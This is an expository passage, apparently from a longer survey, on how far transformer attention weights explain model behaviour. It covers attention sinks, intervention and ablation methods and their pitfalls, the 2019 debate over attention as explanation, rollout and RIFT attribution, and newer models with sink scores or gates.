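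Together, the experiments suggest how to distinguish three cases:

| Intervention on the sink | No-op | Same vector for every input | Content from this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | small effect | large effect | large effect |
| Insert the sink's value vector from another input | small effect | small effect | large effect |
| Insert an ordinary value vector | large effect | large effect | large effect |
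| Mask it | large effect | large effect | large effect |

The first two interventions are enough to distinguish the three cases. Masking has a large effect in all of them, so its results don't show which case applies. It is still common because it only requires changing the scores.

### Registers and gating

Some vision transformers have registers, extra learned tokens that the model processes along with the image and discards at the end. In DINOv2 models with registers, most of the sink weight moved from [CLS] and the patches to the registers. Most register sinks had short value vectors, while a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1. Adding registers therefore changed the positions of both kinds of sink but didn't remove either kind.

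A gate multiplies the coordinates of a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token's own vector. A head with a gate can therefore output almost nothing without using a sink. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with and without gates, and counted a head as having a sink when at least 90 per cent of its attention rows gave half their weight or more to the same token. Per image, gating reduced the number of sinks with short value vectors from 0.25 to 0, but raised the number with value vectors at least half as long as usual from 0.09 to 3.80.

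All these numbers are small relative to the 368 heads counted. The loss of no-op sinks is also uncertain, because the model without gates had only 0.02 of them per image under a stricter rule that requires every row to put at least half its weight on the sink. The increase in the other kind appeared at every threshold, though Fesser and colleagues trained only one model of each type.

The 3.80 sinks may not all broadcast something. The count depends on the length of the sink's value vector, but the gate acts later, on the head's output. A gated head could attend to a token with an ordinary value vector and then close the gate, leaving its output close to zero. Showing that a sink in a gated model is a broadcast therefore requires measuring the output after the gate.

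### Evidence from language models

Fesser and colleagues ran these tests on image models. For language models, the evidence comes from several experiments that each cover part of the question.

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns the cache in which a language model keeps the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. When a text outgrows the cache, the simplest solution is to discard the oldest tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* with Llama 2 13B, a book of 65,000 tokens and a cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose to 5,158, so the model was no longer predicting the text in any useful sense. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40.

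Discarding a token from the cache masks it for all later tokens, in every head and layer. Heads that had put much of their weight on the first tokens must then spread it over ordinary ones, and by the formula above, their outputs should grow. The words themselves contributed little, since perplexity was still low, at 5.60, when Xiao and colleagues replaced the original first tokens with four newlines. It was also low, at 5.43, when they discarded the old tokens but recomputed everything in the remaining window, which gave the model a new first token each time.

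The streaming result shows that the model needs a sink, but it doesn't show whether the sink is a no-op. Newlines at the start of a text may well produce the same value vectors as the original tokens did, in which case the model would recover even if those vectors mattered. Testing whether they matter requires changing the value vector while keeping the attention weights fixed. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shortened the first token's value vector this way in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose, so the vector contributes something in that model.

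*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* studies models that process video, sound and text together. It argues that a sink's value vector, though short, carries a signal that all tokens share. This signal can be small in each head and still add up over many heads and layers, because it keeps a consistent direction.

The paper supports this with several interventions on Qwen2.5-Omni. In the first, it removes whole heads one at a time and measures accuracy on an audio and video understanding test. Removing one head with an average sink weight of 0.755 raised the combined result on two parts of the test by 1.36 percentage points, while removing another with an average of 0.776 lowered it by 3.91 points. A head's sink weight therefore doesn't show whether the head matters.

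This doesn't establish that the sink's value vector causes the difference. The second head also gives 0.224 of its weight to other tokens, and may retrieve something important from them in a few rows. Both examples come from a search through many heads, which will find some large gains and losses by chance.

Another experiment sets the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero. The sink then loses most of its attention, and accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos, falls from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent. In a second model, SALMONN2+, it falls from 51.7 to 37.8 per cent. The paper concludes that the sink's key carries meaningful information. But changing the key alters the attention scores and does not change the value vectors, so the effect resembles masking. Accuracy would also fall if the sink supplied nothing and its weight moved to ordinary tokens.

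The opposite intervention gives the best evidence for a shared signal. The researchers turned the heads' outputs for ordinary tokens slightly towards the direction of the sink's value vector without changing their length. Accuracy rose from 80.1 to 80.8 per cent on one part of the audio and video test, from 75.4 to 75.7 on another and from 59.9 to 60.5 on a third. The tokens also attended less to the sink afterwards, as expected if they already had what it supplies. A direction with no function should not have improved accuracy, but the gains are all below one percentage point, and a comparison with random directions would make the argument stronger.

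*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports a correlation between made-up answers and sinks with long value vectors. This supports the same conclusion, but no intervention has yet tested whether the link is causal.

### A case where the largest weights had little effect

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) created an attention sink artificially. They placed one extra vector at the start of a language model's input and adjusted only that vector until the model could reproduce a whole passage from it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector could hold about 1,440 tokens on average. The added vector received between 20 and 60 per cent of the attention in some layers.

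The embedding also reduced Llama's accuracy from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right continuation of a text from four options. Accuracy fell even though the original text was still in the input. The attention map suggests that this happened because the embedding draws attention away from the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this explanation by masking the embedding in selected layers.

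The embedding was first masked in one layer at a time. Masking it in the earliest layers made the model much worse at reproducing the passage, while its accuracy on HellaSwag stayed the same or improved slightly. The embedding received the most attention in late layers, but masking it in any one of those made little difference to either result.

Masking a single layer may have little effect because other layers do the same work, so Tarasov and colleagues also masked many layers together. When they masked from the first layer upwards, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to its original level after only the first several layers. When they masked from the last layer downwards, accuracy stayed low until the masking reached the early layers. The late layers therefore did not cause the damage, either singly or together. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

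Tarasov and colleagues call the large late weights a symptom of the damage, not its cause. Information from the embedding probably spreads to the other tokens in the early layers and changes all the processing that follows. Masking the embedding in the later layers, where it receives the most attention, can't remove that information from the other tokens.

The result also qualifies the earlier point that masking a resting head's sink can sharply change the head's output. Here, losing the sink in the layers with the largest weights did little harm to the model's accuracy. Perhaps the attention moved to another token with a short value vector, or the change had little effect on later layers. HellaSwag accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the model picks a different one of the four options. And an embedding that researchers optimized to store a passage may not behave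 like an ordinary first token. The study is good evidence that the size of a weight doesn't show which layer matters, but weaker evidence about what ordinary sinks do.

### Sources of error

The result can depend on which replacement vector is used. Zero is a natural choice for a no-op, whose value vector is already close to zero. But if a sink always supplies nearly the same long vector, later layers have never received zero in its place during training and may fail for that reason alone. Suppose the value vector has a norm of 5 and varies between inputs by a vector of norm 0.5. At a weight of 0.95, setting it to zero changes the output by 4.75, which tests whether the constant part matters. Replacing it with its average over many inputs changes the output by less than 0.5 and tests whether the variation matters.

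"Mean replacement" can refer to two different averages. Fesser and colleagues use the average value vector of a head's sinks, which for a no-op is again close to zero. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* uses the average over the tokens of the same input, which is closer to an ordinary value vector. Inserting this second average at a position with a weight of 0.95 has much the same effect as masking, and makes a sink that contributes nothing appear to matter a great deal. The diffusion study also tests mixtures of the original and average vectors, which can show whether the damage grows gradually or appears suddenly.

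A programming mistake can lead researchers to remove the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found one in existing code for switching off heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The model joins these numbers end to end and multiplies them by the output matrix. The first 64 numbers belong to the first head before the multiplication, but afterwards each number combines contributions from all 12 heads. The code set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication, so it removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

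Huang compared the faulty version with a correct one on a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, almost zero. None of the five heads that seemed most important in one version were among the top five in the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. A simple test for the mistake is to set one head's numbers to zero and check that the other heads' numbers just before the output matrix haven't changed.

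Zeroing a single token's value vector before or after projection gives the same result, as long as the projection uses only that head's part of the output matrix. The error comes from cutting out a slice after the heads have mixed.

The outcome measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 answered 99.5 per cent of Huang's copying examples correctly and none of the arithmetic questions used for comparison. An intervention can't lower a score of zero, and when accuracy is near 100 per cent, it can make the model much less confident without changing any answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability the model gave the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

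Removing any part of a model is likely to do some damage, so an effect needs a comparison. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying examples, then measured the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads picked at random and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and it became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). These heads may just matter for many tasks.

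A random ordinary token is a poor comparison for a sink. Zeroing the value vector of a token with a weight of 0.001 does little in any head, because the head's output changes only by the weight times that vector. A better comparison is to insert different value vectors at the sink's own position, which keeps the weight the same and varies only the content.

Masking a token in one layer is also different from deleting it from the text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) study which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones, mainly by deleting a step and running the model again. They also tried masking the step in a single layer, which takes less compute. They note that this only approximates deletion, because deleting a step also changes the key and value vectors of the steps after it. When a step is masked in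 one layer, later steps still carry whatever they took from it in earlier layers. A small effect therefore shows only that the output didn't depend much on reading the token again at that layer.

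## From one head's output to the model's output

A token can supply most of a head's output without affecting the prediction, because the model adds the outputs of many heads to the same residual stream. Suppose two heads each raise the correct next word's score by 4 relative to the only alternative, and the two words would otherwise be tied. The correct word then has a probability of 0.9997. Removing one head lowers this to 0.982, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Someone who removed only one head at a time might conclude that neither matters.

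Later layers can also compensate for a missing contribution. Normalization alone does some of this. Suppose the two heads each add a vector of norm 1 in the same direction, and the rest of the residual stream is perpendicular to that direction and has norm 2. After the model scales the stream to norm 1, the part along the heads' direction is 0.707. Removing one head halves that part before normalization, but after normalization it is 0.447 instead of 0.354 (half of 0.707), so normalization restores about a quarter of the loss. A later head could restore more by writing the missing information itself.

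If removing a head's contribution has little effect on the prediction, the cause could equally be redundancy, where other components already supply the same information, or compensation, where later components change their outputs to replace it. Telling them apart requires comparing the outputs of later heads and layers with and without the contribution. Later components may also make almost no use of the contribution, because each multiplies the residual stream by its own matrices, which may map the head's vector to nearly zero.

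### The dispute of 2019

Before large language models existed, researchers used small text classifiers to debate whether attention explains predictions. In most of these, a recurrent network such as an LSTM reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each position. One attention layer then weights these vectors, and a final layer classifies their weighted sum.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average agreement between attention and gradients.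 The simpler encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so each word's vector contains no information from the surrounding words.

| Task | LSTM | Each word separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
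| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would change the prediction. In one negative film review, the LSTM model put much of its weight on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and produced the same output of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they often found weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

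Hospital notes from patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights there did change the prediction, probably because a few words identify the disease almost by themselves.

A weighted average barely depends on its weights if the vectors are nearly alike, as the masking formula also showed. An LSTM can make them alike by spreading information from one word over many positions. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations, and the last column of the table supports their suspicion. They also cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods tend to disagree with one another, so low agreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention.

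Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided that problem by masking attended items and checking whether the classifier's decision changed. Their main model attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They tested the second step on reviews and on questions sorted by topic.

Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of the texts, neither removal changed the decision. In 8 to 12 per cent, only removing the sentence with the largest weight changed it. Serrano and Smith suggest that the texts are often redundant, with several sentences each carrying enough evidence for the same answer.

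They then removed items in order until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix words, ordering by gradient took fewer removals than ordering by attention in more than half of the texts. Decisions tended to change after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words. When the encoder did no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. The weight on a position was therefore a fair guide to a word's importance only when that position held little information from other words.

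### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the invented weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and inserted them into a finished model, so no trained model had produced them. The search was also easy, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights, while the classifier outputs a single number. Fixing that number and the sum of the weights still leaves 177 independent ways for the weights to vary.

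Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, which had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study. Attention weights can hardly reveal much about a model that barely needs them. On the diabetes notes, where the weights had also mattered in the earlier study, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

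They then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original but with different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as when the search was run separately for each text. On film reviews, a model with clearly different weights scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the two sets of weights were equally informative by giving them to a simple classifier that looks at each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores.

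| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did best with the original weights on three of the four tasks. With the altered weights, it did worse than with equal weights on the two sentiment tasks (SST and IMDB), but better on the two sets of hospital notes. The original model had evidently learned which words were useful for the task. But this doesn't establish that the model relied on those words in a particular text, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter say attention provides "an explanation, not the explanation", and warn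 against treating it as the one faithful account of a prediction.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019). According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), they found that attention agreed with importance measures and human judgement in tasks with two texts, but did not explain predictions in tasks with one. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) reports their reason: attention to a single text works as a gate. Jain and Wallace's results fit the finding only partly. Question answering involves two texts, a question and a passage, but the LSTM's attention weights had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.30 with gradients on those tasks.

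Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, instead changed the training. They added a word-level objective and report that attention in recurrent classifiers can then provide faithful interpretations. This does not help someone reading the attention map of a model already trained without that objective.

### How much of this applies to language models

In these classifiers, the final layer receives only the attention layer's output. In a language model, each head shares the residual stream with many other heads, and information can bypass any one head. A large weight in one head should therefore be a weaker guide to a language model's prediction than to a classifier's. The classifiers also didn't need an attention sink, because their one attention layer always had information to pass on.

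Other differences favour language models. A head compares one token's query with other tokens' keys, which is closer to the tasks with two texts than to a fixed gate. Its output is also a vector, so fewer sets of weights reproduce it than would reproduce a single number. With 1,000 tokens and a head output of 128 numbers, there are still at least 871 independent small changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged. But these changes can't take much weight away from a token with a weight of 0.95 unless the other tokens can together supply nearly the same vector. The freedom that Jain and Wallace exploited therefore mostly makes the smaller weights harder to interpret.

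The mixing problem applies equally to the model's output, as the earlier "Paris" example showed. Reading the last layer's attention weights as weights on words ignores everything that earlier layers have added at each position.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing attention back through the layers to the input words. In their method, called attention rollout, one averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer into a single grid W. The residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, so one mixes W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which represents a token that keeps everything it had:

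A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these grids from the last layer down to the first gives each input token's share in each final vector. Each share is the product of the weights along a route through the layers from the token to the vector, added up over all such routes.

Take three tokens and two layers with the same attention weights. Token 1 can attend only to itself. Token 2 gives 0.8 to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, and token 3 gives 0.8 to token 1 and 0.1 each to token 2 and itself. After mixing in the residual, the rows are:

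| Attending token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Information from token 1 can reach token 3 by three routes. It can stay in place in the first layer and move in the second (1 × 0.4 = 0.40), pass through token 2 (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02), or move in the first layer and stay there in the second (0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22). Token 1's total share is 0.64, compared with about 0.06 for token 2 and 0.30 for token 3 itself.

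Rollout doesn't use value vectors. If token 1 is a sink whose value vector is zero in every layer, attention carries nothing from it to token 3, but after two layers rollout still attributes 0.64 of token 3's final vector to it. The error grows with more layers. With the same weights, token 1's share after L layers is 1 − 0.6ᴸ, which is 0.95 after six layers and 0.998 after 12.

Rollout favours early tokens even without a sink. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, rollout over two layers gives the first token a share of 0.32 in the third, and the second token a share of 0.24. The first token's share is larger because the second token can pass on what it took from the first, but the first cannot attend to the second.

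Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest flow the pipes could carry between it and the output. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must share its capacity.

They tested both methods on a small transformer that predicts whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. For each of 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives, for each layer, the rank correlation between this change and each score.

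| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The plain attention weights were informative in the first layer, where each position still holds little besides its own word, but poor in the middle layers. Tracing them back to the input helped much more than using them directly in this model. In DistilBERT, a larger model tested on a sentiment task, no score had a correlation with gradients above 0.14.

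In the small transformer, every token could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in left-to-right models, and advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

### Tracing single routes in language models

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested this warning on four language models with up to 4 billion parameters, three from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.2. Of their 576 held-out prompts, 448 required the model to look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M", and the other 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

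In each prompt, they chose 12 words and replaced them one at a time with another word of the same kind. They measured each word's influence by how much replacing it changed the model's preference for the correct answer. They repeated every replacement with a different random word and averaged the two effects.

Their own score, RIFT, uses the same mixed grids as rollout but follows only one route. It treats each weight c as an electrical conductance, so a step has a resistance of 1/c, and the resistances along a route add up:

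RIFT = 1 / (lowest total resistance of any route from the word to the answer position)

In the three-token example, the best route from token 1 stays in place and then moves, with a resistance of 1/1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5 and a score of 0.29. Token 2's best route has a resistance of about 21.7 and a score of 0.05, because every route from it includes a step with a weight of 0.05. The score leaves out the many weak routes that rollout adds together.

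Jin and colleagues report these average rank correlations with the measured influence:

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Nearness to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Follow two records | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

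Two replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the model and the text, so no score could have come close to 1. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, an order it would have produced without any information about the words.

The number of routes explains much of this. In a model with 28 layers, a token has 28 possible routes to the next position, but about 3 × 10²⁷ to a position 100 tokens later. Jin and colleagues prove that if all weights were equal, rollout and flow would both increase with distance from the answer, while RIFT would be the same for every token. Real weights aren't equal, but the results show that the bias persists.

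The experiment also provides some of the best evidence that attention weights reflect influence. Jin and colleagues tried an even simpler score, the largest weight that the answer position gives to a word in any layer, averaged over that layer's heads. Its correlation was only 0.03 to 0.20 below RIFT's, which puts it at roughly 0.38 to 0.60. The weights alone therefore predicted a word's influence fairly well, and much better than rollout did.

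RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 words in 115 of the 128 Wikipedia prompts. For these words, the best route was nearly always a single jump to the answer position. In the lookup tasks, the Qwen3 models mostly made this jump at one particular layer. A large weight there may well mark where the model retrieves the answer, although Jin and colleagues didn't intervene on that layer to confirm this.

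Much of the success came from separating the relevant words from the rest. Among the less relevant words in the lookup tasks, RIFT's correlation with influence was only 0.19 to 0.33. The prompts were also short, at 307 tokens or fewer, and every answer was a single token.

If the first column of an attention map is dark, the choice of which words to score matters more than any of these limits. Jin and colleagues scored words from the records, paragraphs and filler text, but never the BOS token. RIFT ignores value vectors, so it would give a high score to a sink that contributes nothing, just as it did to token 1 in the example. Including the value vectors' lengths made little difference in their tests, as expected when the scores leave out the sinks. The study supports reading large weights on ordinary words as a sign of influence, particularly when the model has to find one of those words,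 but it doesn't support reading large weights on sinks that way.

### Adding attention without changing behaviour

A token's attention score can predict its influence without causing it. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether extra attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks would improve a model's use of earlier text. They thought these tokens might help carry information across a clause, so they added a constant of up to 2 to the tokens' scores in every head and layer.

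With the largest constant, 2, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. In absolute terms, both increases were less than 0.003. These increases are surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. Increases of this size would make sense if the tokens already held about 80 per cent of the weight in a row. If they held 20 per cent, their weight would more than triple.

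The added attention did not significantly improve results in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, results were slightly better at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse at 40 to 90, with no net gain. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and treat that result as preliminary.

They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but doesn't determine it, and that these tokens help through what their vectors contain. Inserting a comma at a clause boundary, which gives the model a new position to compute with, hurt GPT-2's predictions less than inserting a random word.

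The experiment doesn't fully support such a general conclusion. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, so they can't be sure that the weights changed at longer distances. A uniform push on all heads also differs from a large weight that one head has learned to give. They did show that more attention to a token doesn't by itself give the model more useful information.

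In their other test, each model read four sentences with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention at that distance had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT and by 90 per cent in Llama, so the model that kept more attention also retrieved more. Dangal and Shakya say that this result is the opposite of what the loss of attention over distance would predict, but the comparison between the two models seems to fit that prediction. Within each model, though, retrieval improved with distance while attention fell. The sentences were also further apart in the longer-distance trials, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

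### Attention as a guide to important steps

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, found a clearer link in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They first gave the model the correct answer and recorded which fifth of the image received the most attention in one layer. They then took 1,429 responses the model had written without being given the answer, and ranked the tokens in each response by how much attention the model paid to that part of the image just before writing each one.

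Masking the highest-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the original answer more than masking low-ranked or random ones. The difference was large (0.85 to 1.01 standard deviations). It also held when the comparison was with masking tokens at similar positions in the response, so position doesn't explain it.

Zheng and colleagues also used attention in training, by giving more credit to tokens whose attention to the image resembled the pattern for the correct answer. The model averaged 73.50 on six image tests, compared with 70.97 after ordinary training of the same kind. The attention weights evidently contained information about which tokens mattered.

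The masking test ranked tokens by how much attention the model paid to the image when it was about to write them, and then removed those tokens. It didn't remove the parts of the image that had received the attention. The test shows that a large weight marked an important moment in the response, but not how much the attended patch contributed to it. People usually read an attention map as showing that contribution. Zheng and colleagues treat attention as a proxy and not as a causal explanation.

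A prompt word can also influence an answer through words the model wrote earlier in its response. Suppose a method attributes 90 per cent of an answer to an intermediate word and 10 per cent to prompt word B, and attributes 80 per cent of the intermediate word to prompt word A and 20 per cent to B. Word A then has a share of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the answer, although its direct share is zero. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) adds up such indirect shares over all the words a model has written. On tasks that require several steps of reasoning, this improved existing attribution methods by up to 40 per cent on average. An attention map for the final answer may therefore show almost no weight on the prompt word that the answer depends on most.

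## Models that let a head attend to nothing

Nearly all the language models described so far use the plain softmax. Since 2025, several open models have let a head write nothing without relying on a sink token. Some add an empty option to the softmax, and others multiply the head's output by a gate. A few research designs drop the rule that a row must sum to one. A weight of 0.95 means something different in each design, so a reader needs to know which one a model uses before interpreting its attention map.

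### An extra score with no value vector

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, which allows it to pay no attention to any token. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash follows this design, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula. Apart from a step that only prevents numerical overflow, it is

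aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

The number b is the learned sink score. Each head has its own, which is the same for every token and text. It gets a share of the attention weight, as each token's score does, but has no value vector. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, gpt-oss discards this share and doesn't rescale the other weights, so they add up to less than one. Some model reports call b an attention sink, although it isn't a token.

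Miller's softmax is the special case in which b is 0, so the empty option adds 1 to the sum of the exponentials. Plain softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.948 in both the row with scores (4, 0, 0, 0) and the row with scores (−1, −5, −5, −5). With Miller's softmax, the two weights differ. The exponentials in the first row add up to 57.6, so the first token gets 54.6 / 58.6, or 0.932. Those in the second row add up to only 0.388, so the first token gets 0.368 / 1.388, or 0.265. The empty option gets 0.017 of the weight in the first row and 0.720 in the second, so readers of the attention map can tell a good match from the least bad of four poor ones.

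Dividing each row by its sum would undo this, because the first token would get 0.948 in both rows again. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding the sink score has the same effect as multiplying every plain softmax weight in the row by one factor,

gᵢ = σ(log Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) − b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. Plotting software that rescales rows therefore removes exactly the information that the sink score added. If a row from such a model adds up to exactly one, either the software has rescaled it or the map includes an extra column for b.

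A token's score now has a meaning, but only relative to b, so the value of b matters too. If b is −4, the first token's weights in the two rows are similar, at 0.948 and 0.905. If b is 4, they are 0.487 and 0.007.

A large row sum is weaker evidence of a match than a large single weight. With b at 0, four tokens that each score −5 get a total weight of 0.026, but 1,000 such tokens get 0.871. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* describes the factor as suppressing heads whose scores are spread thinly over many tokens, but it does so only while the exponentials of those scores add up to less than exp(b). A long text can push the sum above that. By contrast, a single token can get a weight of 0.95 only if its score exceeds b by at least 2.9, however long the text is.

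### First-token sinks that remain

A head that can attend to nothing should no longer need the first token as a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* claims that a learned sink score eliminates the first-token sink, and shows attention maps in which it is absent, but in other tests the sink often remains.

In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a sink score to a 10-billion-parameter pilot model at the AI company MiniMax. The sink score absorbed most of the surplus weight in some heads, but the first token kept a large weight in others, particularly where the sink score received little. The change didn't consistently improve the model's predictions, so they left it out of the final design. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) found that a sink score lowered the first token's weight in a 1-billion-parameter model, but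 that the sink score and the first token together still took a large part of the total. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that the released gpt-oss-20b also has first-token sinks, mostly in its middle layers.

A possible reason is that b has no value vector, so it can replace a sink that supplies nothing but not one that broadcasts information. Some of the remaining sinks may also be ordinary no-ops. Attending to a token whose value vector is zero has the same result as using the empty option, so training does little to move a head from one to the other. A weight of 0.95 on the first token in gpt-oss is therefore still ambiguous, and telling the cases apart requires checking that token's value vector.

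Masking a token is a better test of its influence in rows where the empty option already holds much of the weight. If the first token is masked in a row with scores (−1, −5, −5, −5), the plain softmax moves all its weight to the other three tokens, raising their total from 0.052 to 1. With a sink score of 0, nearly all of it goes to the empty option and the other three tokens total 0.020, so masking doesn't create a large new output that could be mistaken for the first token's influence.

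### A gate after the softmax

A gate acts later, on the finished head output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of gated attention, in work led by Alibaba's Qwen team. In the version that worked best, the head's output becomes

zᵢ′ = gᵢ ⊙ zᵢ, with gᵢ = σ(xᵢ W_g)

Here xᵢ is the normalized residual stream of the attending token, W_g is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The softmax doesn't change, so the weights in each row still add up to one.

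In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention weight without a gate and 4.8 per cent with one. In layer 21, its share fell from 83 to 4 per cent. Qiu and colleagues report the following averages for this model and several weaker gates:

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
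| One value per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
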